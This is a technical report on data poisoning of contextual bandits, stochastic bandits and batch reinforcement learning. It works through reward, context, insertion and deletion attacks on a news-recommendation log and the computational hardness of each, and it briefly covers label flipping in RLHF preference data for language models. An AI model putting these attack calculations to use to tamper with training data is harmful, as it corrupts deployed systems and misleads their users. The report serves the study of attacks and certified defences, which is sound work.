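# Data poisoning beyond reward edits: changing contexts, adding records, deleting records, and how hard each attack is to compute

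## Contextual bandits, data poisoning and what makes an attack hard

Data poisoning is tampering with the data used to train a machine-learning system, such as photographs, medical records or a website's click logs, so that the resulting model serves the attacker. How much harm the attacker can do, and how hard an effective attack is to compute, depends on the kind of tampering possible, such as changing a few numbers in a log or adding and removing whole records. The difference is easy to see in the contextual bandit, a simple kind of decision-making system, because its training reduces to a one-line formula.

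A contextual bandit makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. Each time, it receives information about the situation (the context), picks one of several options (the arms), and gets a number that measures how well the choice went (the reward). It gets no feedback on the options it didn't pick, so it has to try doubtful ones sometimes to learn whether they are good.

### A news site that learns from clicks

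The usual example comes from Yahoo's front page. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes LinUCB, an algorithm designed for that page. The page had one prominent slot and a pool of articles that human editors refreshed every hour. Each article was an arm. The context was a list of six numbers. Five measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was always 1. The reward was 1 if the visitor clicked and 0 otherwise. On logged traffic from May 2009, LinUCB drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context.

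The site logs one record per visit, containing the context, the article shown and the reward. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, point out that sites often update their rule for choosing articles in batches, several times an hour or overnight, and keep it fixed between updates. The log's contents at each update therefore determine what visitors see until the next one.

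The update treats each article separately. Take all the records in which the site showed a given article, stack their contexts as the rows of a matrix X, and put their rewards in a column y. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear model, then gives

θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each number in the context, and xᵀθ is the estimated reward for a visitor with context x. I is the identity matrix. The positive constant λ pulls the weights towards zero and guarantees that the inverse exists. When a visitor with context x arrives, the site computes a score for every article a,

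score(a) = xᵀθₐ + α√(xᵀVₐ⁻¹x), where Vₐ = XₐᵀXₐ + λI,

and shows the article with the highest one. The second term is the exploration bonus. It is large when few similar visitors have seen the article and shrinks as their records pile up, and α sets how much it counts. Without it, an article with an unlucky first hour might never get another chance.

Numbers help here. Suppose the site knows only two kinds of visitor, sports fans with context (1, 0) and politics readers with context (0, 1), and that λ = 1 and α = 0.5. The matrix algebra then falls away. For a politics reader, an article's estimate is the number of clicks it got from politics readers, divided by one more than the number of politics readers who saw it. The bonus is 0.5 divided by the square root of that same denominator. Say 99 politics readers saw article A and 15 clicked: its score is 15/100 + 0.5/10 = 0.20. Say 24 saw article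 B and 2 clicked: its score is 2/25 + 0.5/5 = 0.18. Politics readers get A. (An article that nobody has seen yet would score 0 + 0.5 and go straight to the top, which is the exploration bonus doing its job.)

### Four ways to tamper with the log

Now suppose someone wants politics readers to see B and has access to the site's back end for one night before the update runs. This person might be able to do four things, each of which we call a power.

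Editing rewards means changing a recorded 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Changing one politics reader's record from ignoring B to clicking on it raises B's score to 3/25 + 0.10 = 0.22, and B wins. Editing contexts means changing the recorded type of visitor. Relabeling one sports fan who clicked on B as a politics reader gives B 3 clicks from 26 politics readers and a score of about 0.213, which is also enough to win. Inserting records means adding visits that never took place. Adding one invented politics reader who clicks on B raises its score to the same 0.213.

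Deleting records takes more work in this log, because putting B ahead requires at least three deletions. For example, removing two visits in which politics readers clicked on A and one in which a politics reader ignored B changes the scores to roughly 0.183 for A and 0.185 for B. An attacker with several of these powers can also mix them in a combined attack. Reward edits change only y, while the other three powers also change X, which affects both the estimate and the bonus.

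Some sources classify these attacks differently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes data poisoning as "inserting or modifying training samples" and omits deletion, although an attacker who can overwrite a log can often delete records from it too. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) separates bounded changes to features or labels (the inputs and correct answers in supervised learning) from arbitrary replacement of whole data points, which in this report's terms is a deletion plus an insertion.

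The baseline attacker in this field knows everything: the algorithm, its settings and the entire log. That is a strong assumption. NIST's term for it is a white-box attack, and the reason it gives for studying such attacks is that they test a system against the worst-case adversary. Ma and colleagues give their attacker a narrow goal, which is to make the bandit choose one target arm a* for one target context x*. Their illustration is an attacker who wants a particular article to reach readers from certain political bases. If D is the original log and D′ the tampered one, the attacker's problem is to

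minimise cost(D, D′) subject to: the bandit trained on D′ picks a* for x*.

The size of an attack stands for how conspicuous the tampering is. Ma and colleagues measure it by adding up the squares of all the changes to the rewards. For deletions, a more natural measure is the number of records deleted. The choice of measure can matter a lot. A hundred changes of 0.1 have the same sum of squares as a single change of 1, but they affect a hundred records instead of one.

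Ma and colleagues let their attacker edit only rewards, and they reduced finding the smallest successful change to a convex problem. At the end of the paper, they noted that poisoning contexts, adding data, removing data or combining these could make the problem "non-convex or even combinatorial". They added that some of these settings had already come up in machine teaching, the study of how to design training data that leads a learner to a chosen model.

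### Some terms from optimisation

A convex function is shaped like a smooth bowl, in which a marble released anywhere rolls to the same lowest point. Formally, a function f is convex if f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ tf(x) + (1 − t)f(y) for any two points x and y and any t between 0 and 1. A convex problem minimises such a function over a set that has no dents or gaps, and every local minimum is a global one. The lecture slides *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, treat convex problems as the main exception among optimisation problems, which in general nobody can solve exactly. Solvers handle convex problems reliably and need no starting guess.

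A *non-convex* problem can have several local minima, and a local optimisation method may stop at one that is not the lowest. According to slides by Boyd and colleagues, these methods can handle very large problems, including neural network training, but "provide no information about how suboptimal the point found is". Global methods find the lowest minimum, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

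Choosing which records to delete is a *combinatorial* problem because each record must be either deleted or kept whole. The small log above has 123 records of politics readers, which makes about 10³⁷ possible sets of deletions. A combinatorial problem can still be practical to solve. There are only 302,621 ways to choose three records out of 123, and a laptop can try them all in moments. Some combinatorial problems also have fast exact methods that don't require checking most of the possibilities.

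A bilevel problem is an optimization problem that contains another one. For example, a town that sets a bridge toll has to solve the drivers' problem of choosing routes as part of its own. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) uses the customary names for the two parties, leader and follower. In data poisoning, the attacker leads and the learner's training follows, so every poisoning problem starts out as bilevel. The inner problem disappears when its solution has an explicit formula, as in ridge regression, because the attacker can substitute that formula. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no prediction, has no such formula. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) instead replaces the training step with the condition that the gradient of the training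 loss is zero. After further rewriting, the only non-convex parts left are products of two unknowns.

A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. If certain wedding guests refuse to share a table, for example, checking a proposed seating plan takes a minute, but finding one that works can take very long, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every guest list. Unless P equals NP, which is still an open question, no algorithm solves all instances of an NP-hard problem fast. Plenty of individual instances may still be easy, including the ones an attacker faces.

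These labels overlap, and it is risky to guess which apply from how a problem looks. In his Vancouver talk *Convex Optimization*, Boyd (2004) compared two tasks involving a flat-faced solid described by a list of inequalities. Finding the smallest ellipsoid that contains the solid is NP-hard, but finding the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it is easy enough for a small computer. Bilevel problems can also be harder than they look. Sugishita and Carvalho show that deciding whether the leader can reach a given value is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), even when both levels are linear and the leader controls only a single number between 0 and 1. In their proof, the follower reads off the digits of that number in base three, so one number encodes a long list of yes-or-no choices. The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a locally optimal solution, which is at least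 as good as any nearby solution but may not be the best overall.

### What "hard" can mean

Calling an attack hard may mean that no tampering within the attacker's powers would succeed, that success takes a lot of tampering, or that finding the least tampering that would succeed takes a lot of computation. These meanings are easy to confuse, but you can often infer little about the other two from knowing whether an attack is hard in one sense.

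Whether an attack is possible at all depends on what the attacker can do to the data. In the news site example, suppose two new articles enter the pool, both scoring 0.5 for every politics reader. An attacker who can only edit rewards can't put one ahead of the other, because neither has a reward to edit. An attacker who can insert records needs only one fake click, which raises the chosen article's score to about 0.85.

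Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, combine the question of whether an attack exists with the question of how much it must change the rewards. They study a bandit that plays T rounds while an attacker alters the rewards as they arrive. They call an environment attackable if the attacker can make any reasonable learner pull the target arm in all but a vanishing share of the rounds, with total changes that grow more slowly than T. Their main example has three arms with feature vectors (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2) and a shared true weight vector of (1, 1), so the arms earn 1, 3 and 1 on average. The attacker's target is the first arm. If the attack worked, the learner would pull that arm nearly all the time and see mostly unaltered rewards from it, so its estimate of the second weight would settle near 1. Whatever its estimate of the first weight, the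 estimated rewards of the other two arms would then add up to about 4. The attack fails because at least one of those arms would have an estimated reward of about 2 or more, compared with the target's 1.

Without the third arm, the attack is possible because the attacker can give the learner rewards that fit the weights (−2, 1). Under these weights, the target arm still earns 1 and the only other arm earns 0.

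"Unattackable" in this sense means that an attack would require large changes to the rewards. An attacker with no limit on those changes could also alter the target's own rewards and make everything fit the weights (0, −1). The target would then earn −1 and both rivals −2, so the learner would settle on the target, but the attacker would have to change rewards by about 2 per round for as long as the attack runs. The obstacle also depends on the shared weights. On the news site, every article has its own θ, so lowering the recorded clicks of one article doesn't affect the estimate for another, and this kind of argument doesn't apply.

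In Wang and colleagues' setting, working out an attack takes little computation. Solving a convex quadratic program, which can be done efficiently, shows whether an environment is attackable and, if so, how to attack it. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends this test to a class of reinforcement learning problems, in which each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next. Where the test comes out negative, a successful attack needs a budget that grows in proportion to the length of training, which can make it impractical however easy it is to compute. This holds even against a standard algorithm with no special defences.

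The reverse happens with preference data. Developers often tune language models on records of which of two answers a person preferred, and an attacker might flip some of those labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses this attack for a simplified model in which each flip shifts the gradient of the training objective by a fixed vector, whatever the model's current parameters. To make training produce a chosen target model exactly, the attacker must find a set of flips whose vectors add up to −g, where g is the gradient of the clean objective at the target. Deciding whether any such set exists is NP-hard in general, but a lower bound on the number of flips is easy to calculate. Each vector has length at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. An attacker could therefore know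 that at least 500 flips are necessary but have no practical way to find out whether 500, or any other number, would be enough.

An NP-hardness result usually doesn't protect a system, because an attacker seldom needs the smallest possible attack. If three deletions would be enough and the attacker finds an attack that uses five, politics readers still see B. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) tested this on linear classifiers for images of digits and everyday objects. Its heuristic did about as much damage as attacks that tackled the full bilevel problem, and sometimes more, with far less computation. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) attributes the appeal of heuristic attacks in general to the difficulty of the bilevel problem. Similarly, Costa and colleagues found that attacks from local optimisation made predictions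 worse on most of their eight datasets, but that it remained difficult to prove an attack was the worst possible one.

Another example is ridge regression with categorical features, such as a person's job rather than their age. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) presents a heuristic that produced stronger attacks than earlier methods on benchmark data. However, Costa and colleagues note that only toy examples of the underlying problem could be solved to proven optimality.

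The defender does need the optimum. If a site wants to promise its readers that no attacker can change their recommendations by tampering with fewer than ten records, it has to rule out every such attack, including those that no heuristic has found. To do this, it needs the exact minimum number of records an attack requires, or at least a proven lower bound on that number. When the problem is NP-hard, computing either may be infeasible for all but small logs.

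## Why editing only rewards gives a convex problem

When an attacker can edit only rewards, both attacker and defender can compute the smallest successful attack, even on a large log, because the rewards enter a bandit's scores linearly and in only one place. Ma and colleagues built their attack on this fact.

### From the attacker's wish to linear inequalities

Write Δₐ for the list of changes the attacker makes to the rewards of arm a. The matrix Vₐ = XₐᵀXₐ + λI contains contexts but no rewards, so it stays as it was. At the target context x*, the arm's estimated reward becomes

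x*ᵀVₐ⁻¹Xₐᵀ(yₐ + Δₐ) = pₐᵀ(yₐ + Δₐ), where pₐ = XₐVₐ⁻¹x*.

The list pₐ gives the influence of each of the arm's records, which is how much the estimate at x* rises when that record's reward rises by 1. On the news site with two kinds of visitor, each of the 99 politics readers who saw article A has an influence of 1/100 on the estimate for politics readers, and sports fans have none. Influence is negative if a record's context points away from x*. The attacker then has to raise that record's reward to make the arm look worse at x*.

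The exploration bonus doesn't contain the rewards either. If sₐ is an arm's score at x* before the attack, its score afterwards is sₐ + pₐᵀΔₐ, and the attacker's wish becomes

s_{a*} + p_{a*}ᵀΔ_{a*} > sₐ + pₐᵀΔₐ for every rival arm a.

With 20 arms, there are 19 linear inequalities. A set of reward changes can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per record. Each inequality restricts that point to one side of a flat boundary, so the points that satisfy all 19 form a convex region, one without dents. The origin represents the unaltered data, and the sum of the squared changes is the squared distance from it. The attacker therefore looks for the point in the region closest to the origin. The inequalities stay linear even when all arms share one weight vector, as in the bandits of Wang and colleagues, although each edit then changes every arm's score.

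Defenders can use this linearity too. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses least-squares classifiers because their outputs are linear in the training labels, which makes it practical to certify individual predictions against changed labels.

The inequalities are strict, so the region excludes its boundary. The attacker can therefore shrink any successful attack slightly and still succeed, so there is no smallest successful attack. Ma and colleagues fix this by requiring the target to beat every rival by a margin of at least ε, a small positive number the attacker chooses.

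minimise Σₐ‖Δₐ‖² subject to s_{a*} + p_{a*}ᵀΔ_{a*} ≥ ε + sₐ + pₐᵀΔₐ for every rival a.

With the margin, the region includes its boundary, so if it isn't empty, it has exactly one point closest to the original rewards. A problem with a convex quadratic objective and linear constraints is called a quadratic program. The margin also rules out attacks that would win by less than ε, but this hardly matters in most of Ma and colleagues' experiments, where ε is 0.001.

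### Logs in which no edit works

The region can be empty. Ma and colleagues proved that an attack with margin ε is impossible exactly when some rival arm a meets both of these conditions:

(i) X_{a*}x* = 0 and Xₐx* = 0

(ii) α_{a*}√(x*ᵀV_{a*}⁻¹x*) < ε + αₐ√(x*ᵀVₐ⁻¹x*)

The constant α has a subscript here because some bandit algorithms weight the bonus differently for each arm. Condition (i) means that x* is in the null space of both arms' past contexts, so it is perpendicular to every context in which the site has shown either arm. Then Vₐx* = λx*, so Vₐ⁻¹x* = x*/λ, and the influences pₐ = Xₐx*/λ are all zero, as are the target arm's. Both estimates therefore stay at 0 whatever rewards the attacker writes into the log, and only the bonuses determine which arm wins. Condition (ii) means that the target's bonus isn't big enough to win by ε.

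The attack always succeeds if no rival meets both conditions. If any of the target's records has influence at x*, the attacker can raise the target's score above all the others by changing the rewards in those records enough. If none has, the target's score is its bonus alone. The attacker can then lower the score of every rival whose records do have influence as far as needed, and the remaining rivals already trail by at least ε because condition (ii) fails for them.

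If x* is orthogonal to every context logged for either arm, each arm's bonus is αₐ‖x*‖/√λ, and condition (ii) reduces to (α_{a*} − αₐ)‖x*‖/√λ < ε. In LinUCB all arms have the same α, so the left side is zero, condition (ii) always holds, and the outcome depends only on condition (i). For instance, if only sports fans have seen two articles, no amount of reward editing will put one ahead of the other for politics readers, even if the log has a million records.

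The impossible contexts are more complicated for OFUL, a relative of LinUCB whose α grows with an arm's data. Ma and colleagues mapped them for a toy log with three-dimensional contexts, in which the target arm's only past context is (2, 0, 0) and one rival's is (1, 0, 0). The target's longer context gives it a slightly larger α, so it can beat this rival by ε if x* is long enough. The contexts where the target can't do this form a disc around the origin. Adding a record with context (0, 0, 0.5) to the rival collapses the disc to a line segment longer than the disc was wide, because the record removes a direction from the rival's null space but also raises its α. With plenty of varied data, the only impossible context left is the zero vector.

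The theorem assumes that rewards can take any value, but a click reward can only be 0 or 1, so some attacks that the theorem allows are impossible. On the two-visitor news site with α = 2.36, the value LinUCB's formula gives for a confidence parameter of 0.05, an article that no politics reader has seen scores 2.36 for politics readers. A target article that 99 of them have seen can't overtake it, because even if the attacker turns every record into a click, the target scores at most 0.99 + 0.24 = 1.23.

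### An attack on five records

This example uses a log of five records. Every context is the number 1, λ = 1, there is no exploration bonus, and ties go to the target arm, so the attacker needs no margin. The rival arm has rewards 1, 1, 1 and an estimate of 3/4. The target arm has rewards 0, 1 and an estimate of 1/3. The attacker has to close a gap of 5/12.

Each target record has an influence of 1/3 and each rival record an influence of 1/4. The attacker minimizes the sum of squared reward changes, which penalizes large changes disproportionately, so the best attack spreads the changes over all five records. It changes each reward in proportion to its influence, here in the ratio 4 to 3. Closing the gap exactly then takes an increase of 20/59 ≈ 0.34 in each target reward and a decrease of 15/59 ≈ 0.25 in each rival reward. Both estimates end up at 0.56, the target wins the tie, and the squared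 changes sum to 25/59 ≈ 0.42.

With a single rival and a gap of g, the general formula is

minimum squared cost = g² / (‖p_{a*}‖² + ‖pₐ‖²).

Longer logs make each record less influential. If the target had 2,000 records and the rival 3,000, with the same average rewards, the attacker would have to raise each target reward by about 0.3 and lower each rival reward by about 0.2. The squares of these changes would sum to about 300.

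Any other norm also gives a convex problem, but the attack can look different. If the attacker minimizes the sum of the absolute changes, spreading the change across records has no advantage, and the attacker can change just one influential record. Raising the target's reward of 0 to 1.25 is enough, which makes the total change 1.25 instead of 1.44 and leaves the other four records untouched.

### What changes when rewards are clicks

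Rewards of 1.34 or 0.34 would look odd in a click log. If every reward must be 0 or 1, the attacker has only 2⁵ = 32 possible logs to choose from. This set is not convex, because a value halfway between 0 and 1 is not a valid reward. Ma and colleagues call this version of the problem combinatorial. To attack Yahoo's click data, they let rewards take any value from 0 to 1, solved the resulting convex problem, and then rounded values above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. They tried many thresholds and kept the one that needed the fewest flips while still making the target win.

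| Record | Original reward | Cheapest edit, any value | Cheapest edit, 0 to 1 | A cheapest edit, clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, first | 0 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Target, second | 1 | 1.34 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, first | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Rival, second | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Rival, third | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Squared cost | – | 0.42 | 0.58 | 2 |

On the five records, rounding misses the best attack, which needs only two flips. With a threshold below 0.47, all five rewards become 1 and the rival still wins. Between 0.47 and 0.65, rounding restores the original log. Above 0.65, all three rival clicks disappear and the target wins, but this takes three flips. The convex problem also gives a weak lower bound here, because its optimal value of 0.58 implies only that the attacker needs at least one flip.

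Relaxing and rounding is a common approach. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) uses it for an attack that flips training labels, because integer programming is generally NP-hard.

For Ma and colleagues' attacker, though, the combinatorial problem is easy. Every flip counts as 1 and shifts one arm's score at x* by a fixed amount. If the attacker uses k flips on the target arm, the best choice is the k that raise its score most. Each rival must then fall below that score, which takes the fewest flips if the attacker again starts with the most influential. Repeating the count for every possible k and keeping the smallest total gives the exact minimum, with little computation beyond sorting. In the example, the attacker needs two flips whether none or one of them is on the target.

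Similarly, an infinitely wide neural network trained on a regression loss behaves like kernel regression, whose predictions are linear in the labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) computes in polynomial time exactly how many label flips an infinitely wide network's prediction can withstand. An earlier exact method required solving a problem that is NP-hard in the worst case and handled only a few hundred training points.

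Sorting works because the attacker cares about only one context. With several target contexts, the flip that helps most at one may do nothing at another, so the attacker has no single ranking to follow. The preference attack of Yang and colleagues is an extreme case because its flips must steer every parameter of the model at once. Deciding whether it can succeed remains NP-hard even if the attacker only needs to get close to the target.

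### Bandits that average their rewards

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) extends the derivation to bandits without contexts. Two standard algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB, rank arms by their average reward, with UCB adding a bonus that depends only on counts. An average is linear in the rewards, so the attack is again a quadratic program. The program always has a solution because the attacker can move any arm's average by changing its rewards. The attacker can't control ε-greedy's occasional random choices, so the attack can guarantee success only when the algorithm isn't exploring.

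Thompson sampling is harder to handle. It draws a random score for each arm from a bell curve that depends on the arm's average, then picks the arm with the highest score. The probability that it picks the target arm is an integral that is difficult to work with. Liu and Shroff replaced it with a simpler condition: the probabilities that each rival outscores the target must add up to no more than δ, the failure rate the attacker will tolerate. This condition is convex as long as the target's average is at least as high as every rival's. It is also stricter than necessary, so the resulting attack works but may change the rewards more than it has to.

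### Batch reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an attacker may want to dictate a whole policy, meaning an action for every situation, or state, the learner can face. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies this attack on learners that work from a fixed batch of records. Each record consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. As in the bandit attack, the attacker can edit only the rewards.

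Their simplest victim is a tabular learner, which keeps a separate entry for every pair of state and action. It estimates the transition probabilities P̂(s′|s, a) from how often each next state occurred, and the reward R̂(s, a) as the average of the recorded rewards. It then computes Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. These values satisfy

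Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P̂(s′|s, a) max_{a′} Q(s′, a′).

In each state the learner chooses the action with the highest Q.

The maximum in this equation is an obstacle, because equations that contain one don't generally describe a convex set. But the attacker already knows which action has to attain it. If the attack succeeds, the best action in every state is the one that the target policy π† prescribes. The attacker can therefore write

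Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P̂(s′|s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)),

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a.

Both lines are linear in the rewards and the Q values. The transition estimates P̂ do not depend on the rewards, so they are constants, like Vₐ in the bandit.

If every pair of state and action occurs at least once in the batch, an attack always exists. One that works for any target policy sets the reward to (1 − γ)ε for each target action and to −γε for everything else, which gives Q values of ε and 0. This is usually far from the cheapest attack, but the attacker can estimate the minimum cost before solving anything. For each state, take the highest clean Q value among the other actions, subtract that of the target action and add ε. Let D be the largest of these numbers, or 0 if they are all negative. If T is the number of records, n the smallest number of records for any pair,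 and the cost is the k-norm of the changes with k ≥ 1, then

½(1 − γ) D n^{1/k} ≤ minimum cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) D T^{1/k}.

The bounds can be far apart. In the paper's two-state example, the learner can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. There is one record for each of the four state-action pairs, and γ = 0.9. The clean Q values are 10 for staying and 9 for moving. The attacker wants the learner always to move, with a margin of 1, so D = 2. With the Euclidean norm, the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The optimal attack swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1, which is a change of size 2 in that norm. For a margin of ε the minimum is 1 + ε, so half of this change is due to the margin.

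The paper's other victim, a linear-quadratic controller of the kind that might steer a vehicle, shows that editing only rewards doesn't guarantee a convex problem. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control signal, plus noise, and the controller is designed to keep a quadratic loss small. The learner fits the dynamics to the observed movements and the loss to the recorded rewards. Its best policy is then a linear rule, a = Ks + b, which it finds by solving the Riccati equation, a nonlinear matrix equation. Fixing K at the attacker's target value makes the equation linear, much as fixing the policy removed the maximum.

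But the learner also requires the matrices in its fitted loss to satisfy certain positivity constraints. This makes the fit a constrained optimisation problem with no explicit formula, and the attack remains bilevel. In the 2019 paper, Ma and colleagues move the constraints from the learner to the attacker, who may only use rewards for which an unconstrained fit would satisfy the constraints anyway. An unconstrained least-squares fit amounts to a set of linear equations, so the new problem is convex.

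This convex surrogate excludes some attacks that would work. In the paper's illustration, a learner picks the number a ≥ 0 that minimises (a + 3)², and gets 0. If the constraint is moved outside the minimisation, a must be both the unconstrained minimiser, −3, and at least 0, which is impossible. The surrogate has a solution whenever the target policy is optimal for some admissible loss function under the learner's estimated dynamics, but the attack it finds may change the rewards more than necessary.

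Convexity also depends on how precisely the attacker has specified the goal. A bandit attacker who would accept any of five arms can solve a quadratic program for each and choose the smallest edit. With policies, this quickly becomes impractical, because ten acceptable actions in each of 20 states make 10²⁰ acceptable policies. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, studied a well-meaning version, in which a designer edits rewards to keep an agent away from forbidden actions and doesn't mind which permitted ones it takes. They proved that it is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest edit to within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of state-action pairs. The convex test of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues has a related limitation, because the attacker has to run it separately for each acceptable policy when those policies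 lead to different states. The hardness proof of Banihashem and colleagues doesn't apply when actions don't affect the next state, as in a contextual bandit. The designer can then treat each state separately and find the optimum efficiently.

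## How the problem changes when contexts, insertions and deletions are allowed

Reward edits do not change the matrix Vₐ = XₐᵀXₐ + λI, but editing contexts or inserting or deleting records does. An arm's estimate and exploration bonus both depend on the inverse of this matrix, so the attacker's conditions are no longer linear.

The five-record log shows this with little algebra. Its contexts are single numbers, λ is 1 and the target context is 1, so an arm's estimate is

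estimate = Σxᵢyᵢ / (1 + Σxᵢ²),

where the sums run over the arm's records. As before, the target arm (rewards 0 and 1) starts at 1/3 and the rival (three rewards of 1) at 3/4, every context is 1, and ties go to the target. The bonus setting α is 0 unless another value appears. Reward edits change only the top of the fraction, while the other three powers also change the bottom.

Each arm has its own weights, so the attacker can work on the arms separately. For a chosen level r, the attacker finds the smallest changes that lift the target's score to at least r and push each rival's score to r or below, then adds up their sizes. Trying different levels gives the best attack overall. Finding the smallest change within each arm remains difficult.

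### Editing contexts

Suppose the target has two records, with rewards 0 and 1, and the attacker changes their contexts to a and b. The target's estimate becomes b/(1 + a² + b²), which is at most 0.5 (at a = 0 and b = 1), whereas reward edits can raise the estimate without limit. The rival's estimate starts at 0.75, so changing the target's contexts alone can't put it ahead.

When the rewards stay fixed, ridge regression always limits how high an attacker can push an arm's estimate by changing contexts. Each singular value σ of the arm's context matrix (a measure of how far the contexts extend in some direction) scales the rewards by σ/(σ² + λ), which is at most 1/(2√λ). The estimate at x* therefore can't exceed ‖x*‖‖y‖/(2√λ), whatever contexts the attacker writes into the log. If an article has never had a click, its rewards are all 0, so its estimate stays at 0.

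The attacker also has to lower the rival's estimate. If the attacker changes all three of the rival's contexts from 1 to t, the estimate becomes 3t/(1 + 3t²). This is at most 0.5 when 3t² − 6t + 1 ≥ 0, which means that t is at most 0.18 or at least 1.82. Very short contexts carry little information, so the penalty λ pulls the estimate towards 0. Very long contexts lower the estimate because a reward of 1 at context 2, for example, suggests a reward of about one half at context 1. The attack fails at the original value, t = 1, which lies between the two ranges, so the set of values that work is not convex.

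Changing the three contexts separately doesn't close the gap. The rival's estimate is at most 0.5 exactly when

(z₁ − 1)² + (z₂ − 1)² + (z₃ − 1)² ≥ 2,

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the new contexts. The attacker starts at the centre of a forbidden ball and has to get out of it, and every direction is equally good.

The smallest context attack overall has a squared size of 2.29, compared with 0.42 for the smallest reward edit. It brings both arms to about 0.39 by shrinking the rival's contexts to about 0.14 and changing the target's to about 0.77 and 1.06. If the attacker always scales the rival's contexts together, there is a second local minimum with a squared size of 2.85, where the rival's contexts are at about 1.84. A local optimisation method that starts by stretching the contexts will stop there.

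The attacker can also win by changing a single context, if negative values are allowed. Setting one of the rival's contexts to −0.8 makes the rival's estimate (2 − 0.8)/(3 + 0.64) ≈ 0.33, just below the target's. This attack changes fewer records but requires a larger squared change, 3.24.

The exploration bonus can change which attack works. In this log it equals α/√(1 + Σxᵢ²), so shrinking an arm's contexts makes the arm look less explored and raises its bonus. With α = 0.5, the attack that shrinks the rival's contexts fails because the rival scores 0.88 and the target 0.69. The attack that stretches them still works, with the rival at 0.64 and the target at 0.84.

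The algebra quickly gets harder when each context has several numbers, because the inverse of Vₐ has the determinant of Vₐ in its denominator. For the six-number contexts of the Yahoo page, that determinant is a polynomial of degree twelve in the contexts.

One way to make progress is to restrict the edit. In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) let the attacker add a rank-one matrix cdᵀ to the features. Every record moves in the same direction d, by its own amount listed in c. Such edits include changing one entry or one whole feature. The attacker tries to raise or lower one regression coefficient, which means optimizing a ratio of two fourth-degree polynomials. With either c or d fixed, this becomes a ratio of two quadratics, a problem that can be solved, so the algorithm alternates between optimizing c and optimizing d. It converges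 to a critical point, where no small change to c or d gives a first-order improvement, but that point need not be the best attack.

Li and colleagues also found that in ordinary least squares, which has no λ, an attacker can push the coefficient as far as desired once the budget reaches the smallest singular value of the feature matrix, because the attacker can then make the matrix nearly singular. The ceiling above rules this out for ridge regression.

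Control problems lose their convexity in a similar way. When an attacker edits only the recorded rewards, the learner's estimate of how the system moves stays constant. King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, study an attacker who edits the recorded states instead, as someone who spoofs a sensor might. The learner then estimates different dynamics, Ã, and the Riccati equation for the attacker's target policy K† becomes

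ÃᵀP + P(Ã + B̂K†) + Q̂ = 0.

The matrix P describes future costs, and B̂ and Q̂ are constants. Both Ã and P are unknown, so the equation contains products of unknowns. King and colleagues again alternate between solving for Ã and solving for P, because each is a convex problem when the other is fixed.

They also simplify the goal. Their attacker first looks for the dynamics closest to the true estimate that make K† optimal, then generates a false series of states from them. This keeps the change in the dynamics small, but not necessarily the change in the recorded states. In a simulated system with four state variables, the learner ended up with nearly the policy the attacker wanted.

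Edited states can also contradict other parts of the log. In a control log, each recorded cost depends on the state, so a false state may not match the cost recorded with it. King and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the learner knows the cost function instead of estimating it from the data.

### Inserting records

An insertion attack can be as easy to compute as an attack that edits rewards. If the attacker has already decided how many records to insert, for which arms and with which contexts, every Vₐ is known in advance. The attacker then chooses only the new rewards, which enter the scores linearly, so finding the best ones is a convex problem. The difficulty comes from choosing the number of records, their arms and their contexts.

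Suppose new records in the example must have context 1 and a reward between 0 and 1. The best ones for the attacker are clicks for the target and zeros for the rival. With k of the former and m of the latter, the attack succeeds if

(1 + k)/(3 + k) ≥ 3/(4 + m).

Inserting only clicks for the target or only zeros for the rival takes five records, but mixing them takes three. Two clicks and one zero bring both arms' averages to 0.6, and one click and two zeros bring both to 0.5. The target wins these ties by assumption. If it had to be strictly ahead, the attacker would need four insertions.

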